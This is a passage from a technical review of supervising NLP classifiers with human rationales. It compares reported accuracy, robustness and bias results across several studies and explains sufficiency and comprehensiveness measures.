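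In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues built their own version of the 2007 method and tested it by cross-validation, so that all 1,800 reviews served as test data. It reached 88.9%, compared with 86.4% for a single-word support vector machine without rationales. That gain of 2.5 points is smaller than the 3.7 points on the original 200 test reviews. On two of the clinical tasks, the 2007 method did worse than the word-pair classifier without rationales.

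Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, repeated the film-review experiment and got accuracies of 86.0% with summed sentence vectors, 88.5% with attention learned from labels and 90.0% with rationales. The last two figures differ by three test reviews and come from the best of several runs, so the replication supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size.

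In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, the training data are much scarcer, with 200 labelled reviews with rationales for each aspect of a hotel, such as its location. The researchers also had around 113,000 labelled examples from beer reviews, which they used to train a classifier whose attention was good. They then trained a second network to turn rationales into attention like that classifier's, and applied it to the 200 hotel reviews to produce targets for the hotel classifier. Their baselines included a linear support vector machine trained on the 200 labels and earlier methods of using rationales, including the one from 2007. On average, the new method made over 15% fewer errors than the best baseline in the transfer from beer to hotels. This improvement can't be attributed entirely to the rationales, because the method also uses the beer labels and 14,472 unlabelled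 hotel reviews.

The paper also tests how well human rationales work as a target for attention. The researchers trained a model on a large number of hotel labels, then used its attention to guide a second model trained on only a small subset of them. The second model's accuracy averaged 89.98% over three hotel aspects, compared with 85.22% when human rationales guided the attention. Attention learned from many labels was therefore a better guide than human rationales. This "oracle" has no practical use, since anyone with that many labels would train on them directly, but it suggests that rationales partly substitute for labels and will matter less as labels accumulate.

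### The gain shrinks as labels accumulate

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) measures how much explanations help by training a student model to reproduce a teacher's answers, with and without the teacher's explanations. (Hartmann and Sonntag cite this study by its 2022 journal date.) The student sees explanations only during training. In some experiments the teachers are people, which is ordinary rationale supervision. In others the teacher is a model, and the score is how well the student predicts the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones.

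The table shows results for students based on BERT. For sentiment, the students are trained with attention regularisation. For question answering, the human explanations link a phrase in the question to the passage phrase that refers to the same thing, and the training penalty pushes attention from one towards the other. The question-answering scores are F1, which here measures overlap with the expected answer.

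| Task and source of explanations | Training examples | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, people | 600 | 75.5 | 81.5 | 6.0 |
| | 900 | 79.0 | 83.1 | 4.1 |
| | 1,200 | 81.1 | 84.0 | 2.9 |
| Question answering, people | 500 | 28.9 | 37.3 | 8.4 |
| | 1,500 | 43.7 | 49.6 | 5.9 |
| | 2,500 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 5.0 |
| Question answering, a model | 250 | 25.0 | 32.9 | 7.9 |
| | 4,000 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 2.9 |
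| | 16,000 | 61.6 | no gain | 0 |
| Film reviews, a model's attention | 1,000 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 2.4 |
| | 2,000 | 92.6 | 95.2 | 2.6 |

BERT trained on 600 film reviews with human rationales was about as accurate as BERT trained on 1,200 without them (81.5% against 81.1%). A 2007 study found the same break-even point with a different kind of model. The BERT result needs some caution because the baseline is weak. In 2007, a support vector machine reached 86.9% with 800 labels, which BERT did not match even with 1,200 labels and their rationales. The two studies may not have used the same test reviews, but a model with such low initial accuracy has more to gain from any kind of help. The benefit also depended on the training method. With 600 reviews, multitask training on the same rationales was slightly less accurate than training without rationales.

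For question answering, a model trained on 1,500 examples with human explanations scored slightly higher than one trained on 2,500 examples with labels alone. The study doesn't report how long it took to link the phrases, so it is unclear whether using explanations saved annotation time.

Experiments with model teachers test whether explanations help a student imitate the teacher, not whether human rationales help more than extra labels. A model's explanation is useful for imitation because it shows which words the model relied on. On film reviews, explanations based on the teacher's attention gave the highest scores, while those made with LIME hardly helped a BERT student. Pruthi and colleagues also gave students randomly chosen words as explanations. These did little for BERT, but for an older type of network with no attention, trained on 4,000 reviews, they gave a gain of 4.7 points, compared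 with 7 points from the attention-based explanations. A student can evidently benefit from the extra training task even when the explanation carries no information.

When a model generates the explanations, nobody has to mark rationales by hand, although someone still has to label the teacher model's training data. Experiments with these explanations measure the gain over a wider range of training sizes than the human data cover. In question answering, the gain fell from 7.9 points with 250 examples to zero with 16,000.

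### Rationales against the same number of extra reports

*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison. The task was to identify from a pathology report which of 69 sites in the body the cancer began in. The researchers trained on 87,252 reports from the cancer registries of New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah, each with at least one rationale, and tested on 22,012 reports from the same registries. They then added 96,679 rationales to the training set, each as a separate short text with the same label as its report. As a control, they instead added 96,679 more labelled reports with the same distribution of cancer sites as the rationales.

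The experiments used two models. One is Clinical Longformer, a BERT-like model pretrained on medical text that can process up to 4,096 tokens at once. The other adds a layer of attention over words and phrases. Besides accuracy, the table gives macro-F1. For each cancer site, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that site that are correct with the share of that site's reports that the model identifies. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average across all sites, so a rare cancer counts as much as breast cancer, which makes up 29% of the training reports.

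| Training data | Longformer: accuracy | Macro-F1 | With phrase attention: accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| + 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| + 94,176 rationales with sufficiency above 0.2 | 0.890 | 0.586 | 0.904 | 0.620 |
| + 80,950 rationales with sufficiency above 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.580 | 0.904 | 0.610 |
| + 96,679 reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

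For the plain Longformer, adding rationales led to about 66 more correct answers on the test set, while adding the extra reports led to about 400 more. Switching to the second model without adding any data improved accuracy far more than the rationales did.

With phrase attention, rationales came closer to matching extra reports. They produced half of the accuracy gain that extra reports did and about 70% of the macro-F1 gain, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two kinds of training data overlap on both measures. The macro-F1 intervals are probably too narrow. Their width matches what the formula for a simple proportion gives for 22,012 reports, but macro-F1 depends heavily on rare cancers, several of which have fewer than ten test reports.

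Metzner and colleagues tried to improve the rationales by dropping those with low sufficiency. They scored sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in the model's probability for its original prediction when it reads the rationale instead of the full report, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a score of 0.4. Removing the 2,503 rationales that scored 0.2 or less raised the Longformer's macro-F1 from 0.571 to 0.586. A stricter threshold gave both models a lower macro-F1 than the 0.2 threshold did, and the second model did worse than with no filter, which suggests that low sufficiency is not a good sign of a harmful rationale. Neither threshold changed accuracy by more than 0.002.

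They also tested the effect of scarce rationales by adding only 100, 500 or 1,000 for each of ten common cancer sites. With the plain Longformer, the F1 score for stomach cancer fell steadily from 0.789 to 0.766 as the number of rationales rose. For kidney cancer it went from 0.521 to 0.522, then 0.554, then 0.432. The model had never correctly identified thyroid cancer from reports alone, and its F1 for that site rose from 0 to 0.226 with 100 rationales but was only 0.089 with 1,000. Overall accuracy barely changed, and macro-F1 fell in most cases. Filtering by sufficiency did not make the pattern more regular.

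The paper calls these scenarios "low-resource", but only the rationales were scarce. The model still had all 87,252 labelled reports. The study never tested training with only a few hundred labels, so its erratic scores do not contradict the gains that Pruthi and colleagues found in that setting.

### Would more labels be the better investment?

Metzner and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants higher accuracy should label more documents instead of marking rationales. Their results show that labelling one more document usually improves accuracy more than marking one more rationale. This alone doesn't justify the recommendation, which also depends on what each costs and on whether the comparison was fair to rationales.

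The average rationale has about 14 words and the average training report 594, so the control gave the model roughly 40 times as much additional text. That text was also new, whereas the rationales came from reports the model had already been trained on. About one rationale in six had only one or two words, as did half of those for prostate cancer. Such fragments were unlikely to improve the model as much as complete reports.

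The rationales also came from an unusual set of cases. The registries use an automatic coder, and specialists check about a tenth of the reports that it codes with enough confidence. When specialists disagree with its diagnosis, they enter the right one and highlight the evidence. The training set therefore consists almost entirely of reports that the coder got wrong, while nearly 90% of the test reports are a random sample from the general pool. New Jersey also supplied 83% of the training reports but only 49% of the test reports. If the control reports came from the general pool, as the description suggests, they would have made the training data more like the test data, which rationales from the original reports could not do. Part of the advantage of extra reports may therefore be due to a better sample.

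Another limitation is that both models used rationales as separate examples, whereas the gains in Pruthi and colleagues' study came from a different method. Metzner and colleagues chose separate examples after preliminary tests, but those tests were inconclusive. Multitask training did worse than training on reports alone, with a macro-F1 of 0.525 against 0.547. However, a Longformer with an extra attention layer that used the rationales as a mask reached an accuracy of 0.897, against 0.885 for the plain Longformer with rationales as separate examples. The extra layer may account for this difference, because the phrase-attention model scored 0.898 without any rationales. Nobody compared an explanation loss with the additional reports.

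The study matched the number of items and does not report annotation times. Extra reports raised the plain Longformer's accuracy by 1.8 points and rationales raised it by 0.3, so by a rough calculation, rationales would be the better use of annotators' time only if marking one took less than a sixth of the time needed to label a new report. For the model with phrase attention, the gains were 0.8 and 0.4 points, so the limit is half. This calculation assumes that gains grow in proportion to the number of examples, which if anything favours rationales, because the first few thousand extra reports would probably help more than the last.

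Zaidan and colleagues' annotators spent between 0.6 and 3.5 times as long marking rationales as they did labelling. At those rates, adding labels would be a better use of annotators' time for both pathology models. But the specialists at the registries had already read the report and found the error before they highlighted anything, and 90% of the training reports have only one rationale. Highlighting a single phrase at that point might take a few seconds. Metzner and colleagues partly accept this argument, since they agree with Zaidan and colleagues that recording the label and the rationale together gives the most benefit for the effort.

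Sometimes rationales already exist. Researchers who assess clinical trials for bias record the sentences that support their judgement so that others can check it, and Zhang and colleagues used these sentences as their rationales. Software may also be able to supply rationales. Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification*, were surprised to find that automatically generated rationales were just as helpful as human ones. In both cases, annotators spend little or no extra time marking rationales. But labels sometimes already exist too. The registries' pool held about 1.57 million reports with a known cancer site, so the alternative to using rationales for this task was to train on more of those reports.

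The case for rationales is stronger when there are no more texts to label. Among those 1.57 million reports, only 181 concern cancer of the trachea and 55 cancer of the placenta. Metzner and colleagues suggest marking rationales for the rarest cancers first, much as Zaidan and colleagues proposed in 2007 for rare categories in general. But Metzner and colleagues tested small numbers of rationales only on common cancers, so their suggestion remains untested.

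## Do rationales help on unfamiliar data and against bias?

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from test texts of the same kind as the training texts, and such tests don't show which cues a model relies on. Suppose that in one collection of film reviews, the word "sequel" appears in 90% of the negative reviews and 10% of the positive ones. A model that only looks for "sequel" will be right 90% of the time, and so might a model that relies on the reviewer's opinions. Restaurant reviews hardly ever mention sequels, so the first model will do little better than chance on them, while the second may do nearly as well as before. Rationales that leave "sequel" unmarked could therefore make a model much more accurate on restaurant reviews without improving its accuracy on film reviews.

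Papers use "robustness" for at least three outcomes: accuracy on texts from a new source, resistance to inserted misleading sentences, and freedom from bias against the groups a text mentions. The evidence for each is quite different.

### Accuracy on a new source

Joshi and colleagues designed ER-Test to compare explanation losses on out-of-domain data. For sentiment analysis, they trained BigBird, a BERT-like model that can read up to 4,096 tokens, on SST snippets and their rationales, then tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and the long film reviews from 2007. For natural language inference, they trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI, a separate collection of sentence pairs. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs, as percent accuracy for sentiment and percent macro-F1 for inference.

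| Word scores and loss | SST (in-domain) | Amazon | Yelp | Film reviews | e-SNLI (in-domain) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input-times-gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input-times-gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
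| Learned extractor, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

The five models score within half a point of each other on SST but range from 74.7% to 96.2% on the film reviews, so in-domain accuracy would not have helped anyone choose between them.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that rationales make little difference in-domain but can bring large gains out-of-domain. Absolute error has an advantage on unfamiliar sentiment data, but no loss is consistently best on inference. The sentiment gains are less certain than the averages suggest, because the label-only model's accuracy on film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over its three runs. The paper reports significant gains for input-times-gradient with absolute error, but applying its own test to the published means and standard deviations gives p-values of about 0.12 for Amazon and Yelp and 0.15 for film reviews,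 above its threshold of 0.05. On MNLI, the gains from squared error and order loss do meet the threshold, with p-values of about 0.03. The in-domain gain on e-SNLI from squared error also meets it, although the paper reports no significant in-domain gains.

The MNLI gains also start from a weak baseline, with a macro-F1 of only 46 on a task with three labels. A plain BERT in another study labelled over 72% of MNLI pairs correctly. Macro-F1 and accuracy are different measures, but the ER-Test model clearly had far more room to improve than that BERT.

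In that other study, *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained BERT on 550,152 sentence pairs and supervised the attention from the start token in the final layer. They tried supervising each of the 12 heads separately, ranked them by the benefit, then compared supervising the best 1, 3, 6, 9 or all 12, and found that three worked best. The training targets combined the words that e-SNLI annotators had highlighted with the content words of their written explanations. The table gives accuracy averaged over 25 runs.

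| Test set | What it contains | Labels only | With rationales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Pairs from the training source | 89.77% | 90.17% | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 79.36% | 80.15% | +0.79 |
| MNLI, matched | Pairs from a new source | 72.28% | 73.19% | +0.91 |
| MNLI, mismatched | Pairs from a new source | 72.52% | 73.36% | +0.84 |
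| HANS | Pairs on which common grammatical shortcuts fail | 56.83% | 58.42% | +1.59 |
| ANLI | Pairs people wrote to be difficult for models | 31.81% | 31.41% | −0.40 |

The gains on SNLI and MNLI are small but well established, given the many runs. On MNLI, rationales removed about 3% of errors. The HANS gain is no longer significant after correcting for the number of test sets, and ANLI accuracy is no better than guessing among three labels. SNLI-hard is part of the SNLI test set, so its result is evidence about reliance on cues rather than performance on data from a new source.

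When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the attention targets within each sentence, accuracy on SNLI and MNLI fell below that of the label-only model, so the extra training term alone did not produce the gains. One possible reason for the gains is that supervision shifted attention towards the premise. The premise and the separator after it received 23% of the start token's final-layer attention in the label-only model and 51% when all 12 heads were supervised. A model that attends more to the premise should be less easily misled by the hypothesis, which fits the larger gain on SNLI-hard. However, attention alone can't establish that the model's labels depend on the marked words.

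The choice of attention heads mattered mainly in-domain. When Stacey and colleagues instead supervised the average of all the heads, adapting Pruthi and colleagues' method, the gain was about half as large on SNLI (in-domain) but almost the same on MNLI (out-of-domain). They also rebuilt LIREx, a pipeline of several models that generates written explanations, and its accuracy rose 1.02 points on SNLI but fell 0.85 on MNLI. With DeBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, attention regularisation raised SNLI accuracy by only 0.10 points, to 92.69%.

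### Edited and artificial texts

A new source differs from the old one in many ways at once. ER-Test also uses contrast sets, which contain test texts edited just enough to change their meaning. The strictest measure is consistency, the share of texts for which the model correctly labels the original and every edited version.

For sentiment, input-times-gradient with absolute error raised consistency from 73.9% to 81.5%. For inference, the same method raised accuracy on the edited pairs from 43.7% to 52.0% but consistency only from 16.8% to 17.5%, so the model became only slightly better at following a change of meaning.

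Functional tests check a single ability with short sentences built from templates. For example, "Nolan is not a great director" tests negation, while other templates add typos or swap names. With input-times-gradient scores, every loss except Huber significantly lowered the average failure rate. Order loss did best, although it had done badly on new sources of sentiment data. Attention gave mixed results, and the learned extractor failed more often than the label-only model. Joshi and colleagues found that tests involving names were the main exception to the improvement.

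### How many rationales does it take?

In one ER-Test experiment, only some of the SST snippets had rationales. The researchers chose these snippets either at random or because the label-only model gave no word in them a high score. All the models used input-times-gradient with absolute error.

| Snippets with rationales | How chosen | Amazon | Yelp | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
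| 5% | At random | 91.6% | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| 5% | Low word scores | 92.4% | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| 50% | At random | 90.3% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 50% | Low word scores | 90.6% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| All | | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |

About 350 well-chosen rationales did as well as the full set. Oddly, ten times as many did worse. This could be due to chance or to the training set-up, which filled at least a third of every batch with marked snippets, however few there were. On the functional tests, none of the partial sets improved on labels alone.

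A word list worked about as well as rationales for individual snippets. Joshi and colleagues merged two published lists into one of about 170,000 sentiment words and phrases, and training on it gave 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on film reviews. This is not very surprising, since the SST rationales come from an algorithm applied to phrase ratings. Sentiment classification may only require learning which words usually express an opinion. On the functional tests, the word list was less reliable than the snippet rationales.

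Joshi and colleagues also compared the benefits of labels and rationales for the same annotation time. On average, crowd workers took 141 seconds to label a snippet, 110 seconds to mark a rationale when they already knew the label, and 263 seconds to do both. The researchers used these times to calculate how many existing SST labels or rationales to add to a starting set of 1,000 labelled snippets for each time budget. They found that 30 minutes of marking rationales improved out-of-domain accuracy about as much as 24 hours of labelling. Rationales were better for budgets up to about five hours, and labels, with or without rationales, were better for the largest budgets.

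However, annotators can mark only 16 rationales in thirty minutes, and they can add 615 labels in 24 hours. With three runs per condition, it is hard to tell the effect of 16 rationales from chance. The labelling time also looks far too long for snippets that average 19 words. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators needed 7 to 25 seconds for every thousand characters, roughly ten times as much text. Most of the crowd workers' time was probably overhead for each task, so a better-organised project would collect many more labels in 24 hours. The comparison also limits what rationales can do when there is a lot of annotation time, because marking all 1,000 starting snippets takes about 31 hours and leaves nothing more to mark.

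### Resistance to inserted text

A model that selects words or sentences before predicting a label should be able to leave out a misleading sentence. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He et al., 2022) tested this by adding a sentence to each test text without changing the correct label. Random words and unrelated Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only one or two points. The strongest attack used sentences that resembled the question or claim. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, the added sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried."

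The table shows scores before and after this attack, averaged over insertion at the start and end of the text. Scores are accuracy in percent for FEVER and MultiRC, and F1 for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. SQuAD has no human rationales, so the researchers used the sentence containing the answer instead.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, labels only | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
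| Full text, rationales as a second task | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 87.0 → 57.3 |
| Extractor and predictor, labels only | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Extractor and predictor, with rationales | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

Chen and colleagues measure robustness by how far a model's score drops under attack. By that measure, extraction helps on all three datasets when the extractor is trained without human rationales, and rationale supervision makes it less robust. On SQuAD, for instance, supervision increases the extractor's drop from 20.6 to 30.0 points. But the supervised extractor scores higher on clean texts, and the two versions score almost the same under attack. The drop also overstates the benefit of extraction itself. Extraction does help on FEVER, but on SQuAD the model that reads the full text still has the highest score under attack.

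On FEVER, when the inserted sentence came first, the supervised extractor selected it in 88% of cases, compared with 56% for the unsupervised one. The supervised extractor also selected the human rationale more often. Training on rationales seems to have made it more likely to pick sentences that resemble the claim, as the attack sentence is designed to do. Measuring agreement with human rationales on clean texts does not reveal this weakness.

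Chen and colleagues then trained the extractors to reject irrelevant text by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalising the extractors for selecting them. Under attack, FEVER accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.1% with human rationales and from 82.6% to 87.0% without them. Examples of text to ignore evidently helped more here than further examples of text to select.

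The researchers tested two review datasets without using human rationales, and the results depended heavily on the wording of the attack. When they added sentences such as "The tea looks horrible" to beer reviews, the full-text model fell from 93.8% to 59.5%, while the extractor fell only to 88.0%. For hotel cleanliness, the extractor fell further, from 94.0% to 59.3%, while the full-text model fell from 99.5% to 79.3%. The hotel extractor selected words like "dirty" almost every time, even in a sentence about a car.

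### Bias towards named groups

Mathew and colleagues measure bias on HateXplain with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post (hateful or offensive) gets a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They calculate three versions of this AUC for each of ten groups.

| Measure | Toxic posts | Normal posts | What a low value means |
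|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | Mention the group | Mention the group | The model confuses toxic and normal posts about the group |
| BPSN | Do not mention it | Mention it | It tends to flag harmless posts about the group |
| BNSP | Mention it | Do not mention it | It tends to miss attacks on the group |

They combine the values m for N groups with the formula (1/N · Σ m⁻⁵)^(−1/5), which gives most weight to the groups with the lowest values. For two groups, AUCs of 0.9 and 0.6 combine to 0.67, whereas their ordinary average is 0.75.

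The next table compares BERT and an older recurrent network, each with and without attention regularisation. Plausibility here is the F1 overlap between the five highest-attention words and the words people marked.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 0.674 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.497 |
| BERT, with rationales | 0.687 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.411 |
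| Recurrent network, labels only | 0.614 | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 | 0.369 |
| Recurrent network, with rationales | 0.629 | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 | 0.506 |

Mathew and colleagues write that rationales reduced bias on every measure. That is true of BERT, but the recurrent network's score fell on BPSN, which captures the flagging of harmless posts. BERT's plausibility got worse as its bias scores improved, so closer agreement with people about which words matter probably doesn't explain the improvement. Some groups may also have only ten or so targeted posts in the test set, because they included any group targeted in at least 100 posts and used a tenth of the data for testing. The bias measure gives extra weight to the groups with the worst results.

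*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* offers a cleaner check because it varies only the weight of the explanation loss. As the weight increased from 0 to 100, BERT's plausibility on HateXplain rose from 0.122 to 0.678, while the subgroup score stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 and macro-F1 changed little. Because the model's subgroup score was about the same without rationales, something else in the set-up must explain why it is lower than the 0.807 above, although the paper attributes the gap to a trade-off between explainability and fairness.

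In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied English posts from HateXplain and posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They merged hateful and offensive posts into one harmful class and applied a KL explanation loss only to that class. The table shows three of the four attribution methods they tried. The fourth, integrated gradients, gave F1 scores of 0.83 in English and 0.84 in Hinglish. Plausibility is again word-level F1, using the highest-scoring words.

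| Word scores used in training | English: F1 | Plausibility | Hinglish: F1 | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 0.82 | Not given | 0.83 | Not given |
| LIME | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Attention | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

The gains in F1 are at most two points and bear little relation to plausibility. LIME and attention reached the same F1 in English, even though agreement with the annotators was three times as high for attention. The table has no plausibility figures for the label-only models, so it is unclear whether training improved agreement. It also has no measure of group bias, although the paper presents the method as a way to moderate anti-Muslim hate without suppressing legitimate religious expression.

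Joshi and colleagues tried to reduce bias more directly. They trained on posts from a white-supremacist forum and built the rationales from a list of group names, marking the names as unimportant and every other word as important. Their bias score is the sum of the absolute differences between the false-positive rate for posts containing each group name and the overall rate, so lower is better. Four of the five losses they tried made bias worse on the forum posts and on two unfamiliar datasets. Squared error, for instance, raised the score on the forum posts from 1.11 to 2.18. The fifth, order loss, lowered the score from 1.11 to 0.56 on the forum posts, from 1.64 to 0.92 on tweets, and from 1.09 to 0.59 on posts from Gab.

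Order loss only requires the other words to score higher than the group name. The other losses also push the score of every remaining word towards one, including words like "the" and "of", which may be why they did harm. Order loss never lowered accuracy by more than 0.3 points on the three datasets, and raised it from 89.4% to 92.8% on Gab. Still, a model that flagged nothing would have a bias score of zero, and would also be fairly accurate where most posts are harmless. The results would need to include the share of hateful posts each model caught to rule this out.

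## What do sensitivity measures reveal about human rationales?

The benefit of rationale supervision varies so much between datasets, losses and models that it would help to know beforehand whether a set of rationales is worth training on. Sensitivity measures seem to offer a way to check this with little computation, because they need only a model already trained on labels. Researchers remove some words from a text, rerun the model and record how much its confidence changes.

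Sufficiency measures how well a model's prediction holds up when the model is given only the rationale. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction weakens when the rationale is removed. DeYoung and colleagues included both measures in ERASER to test words chosen by attribution methods. If removing those words hardly affects the model's confidence, the method has probably misidentified what the model uses. A low score for a human rationale is harder to interpret, because the person may have left out evidence or the model may be relying on something that no person would cite.

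### Formulas and signs

Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label when it reads the full text x. For the same label, let p(r) be the probability on the rationale alone, p(x∖r) the probability on the text without the rationale, and p(∅) the probability on an empty text. Carton, Rathore and Tan define the measures as

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x∖r))

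Suppose a model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.7 on the rationale alone and 0.6 without the rationale. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.8, and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If removing words makes the model more confident, the formulas count the change as zero, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1.

Papers agree that higher comprehensiveness is better, but they disagree about the direction of sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues report how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the rationale, so a good rationale has a low score. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the subtraction, so the same rationale's score has the opposite sign and higher is better.

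| Source | Sufficiency | Value in the example | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | p(x) − p(r) | 0.2 | Lower |
| Hsia and colleagues | p(r) − p(x) | −0.2 | Higher |
| Carton and colleagues | 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r)) | 0.8 | Higher |

Papers still score sufficiency in opposite directions. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) treats lower sufficiency as better, while *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) uses a version in which higher is better.

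The scores of 0.8 and 0.3 are also on different scales. In the example, a rationale with no words in it would still have a sufficiency of 0.6, because the model gives the label a probability of 0.5 on empty input. Carton and colleagues correct for this with the null difference, p(x) − p(∅), which here is 0.4. They rescale sufficiency so that an empty rationale scores 0, and divide comprehensiveness by the null difference:

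normalised sufficiency = (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

normalised comprehensiveness = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

In this example, the model's confidence is 0.4 higher with the full text than with no text. The rationale alone produces half of that rise. Removing the rationale eliminates three-quarters of it, since the other words alone produce only a quarter. The remaining quarter appears only when the model processes the rationale and the other words together.

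### Human rationales in four types of model

Carton and colleagues calculated these scores for the human rationales in six datasets: WikiAttack, SST, the film reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. They trained four types of model on the full texts: logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees), an older recurrent network, and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They removed words by deleting them from the text.

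RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but on five of the six datasets the human rationales had lower sufficiency in RoBERTa than in the two simplest models. This reflects the models' confidence more than the quality of the rationales. If a model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.6 on a full review and 0.5 on an empty one, even an empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.9. If a more confident model's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.5, the same empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.51. Normalising largely removed the weaker models' advantage, but it can also distort scores. Logistic regression often gave probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7 on SST, so its null differences (the drops in probability from full to empty input) were small, and dividing by them produced very high scores.

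For RoBERTa, comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 before normalisation. It was highest for e-SNLI and second highest for the film reviews, even though the film annotators had not tried to mark all the evidence. A high score means that the model's confidence depends on the marked words. The name is misleading because plenty of evidence may still be unmarked.

Low scores can have different causes. In a FEVER text about the album *No Way Out*, the rationale left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In one Wikipedia comment, the annotator missed a second insult. Sufficiency was 1.0, but comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the remaining insult was enough for the model to make the same prediction. In an e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" on it in the hypothesis. The two marked words explain the contradiction well, yet their sufficiency was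 0.002 and their comprehensiveness 0.999. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to learn that the words conflict.

The "no attack" class in WikiAttack produces the most misleading scores. The harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one ." has an empty rationale with a sufficiency of 0.971. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so removing every word lowers its confidence by only 0.029. Before normalisation, the rationales for harmless comments scored higher on sufficiency than those for attacks, although they contained few words or none. After normalisation, they were barely more informative than an empty text.

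On FEVER, removing the rationale seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but the difference disappeared after normalising to account for the model's default answer. On the film reviews and MultiRC, comprehensiveness remained higher for negative labels even after normalising, so a default answer cannot explain that gap.

Scores vary even while a single model trains. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after about one pass through the training data, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept fluctuating, especially sufficiency on FEVER. A small difference in scores between two sets of rationales could therefore depend on when training stopped.

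### Accuracy on the rationales alone

A model can lose confidence without changing its predicted label, so Carton and colleagues also measured sufficiency-accuracy, the model's accuracy when given only the rationales. Accuracy dropped considerably on e-SNLI, where sufficiency was 0.77, but rose on MultiRC, where sufficiency was 0.85. It fell on SST, even though sufficiency there was almost the same as on MultiRC.

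Accuracy can rise while confidence falls because sufficiency compares the model with its own original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. If RoBERTa misclassifies a full text and the rationale leads it to the correct label, accuracy goes up, but the rationale gets a lower sufficiency score because it changed the model's prediction.

The researchers then trained new models on rationales alone, so that short fragments would no longer differ from the training data. When tested on rationales, these models were more accurate than models trained on full texts on four of the six datasets, most clearly on e-SNLI. On three of those four, they were also more accurate than models trained and tested on full texts. Based on both tests, Carton and colleagues judge the rationales to be strong for FEVER, MultiRC and the film reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and WikiAttack.

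They see this as a hopeful sign for learning from rationales, since a model that could select the same words as a person might become more accurate. The e-SNLI result only weakly supports this, because retraining also lets a model learn to exploit label leakage, which a model trained only on full texts has had no chance to do.

### Fidelity curves

Neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness penalises a rationale for being too long. If someone marks the whole text, sufficiency is perfect and normalised comprehensiveness is 1. To detect unnecessary words, Carton and colleagues drop a random share of the marked words, from none to all in steps of 5%, and recalculate both normalised scores to produce two fidelity curves.

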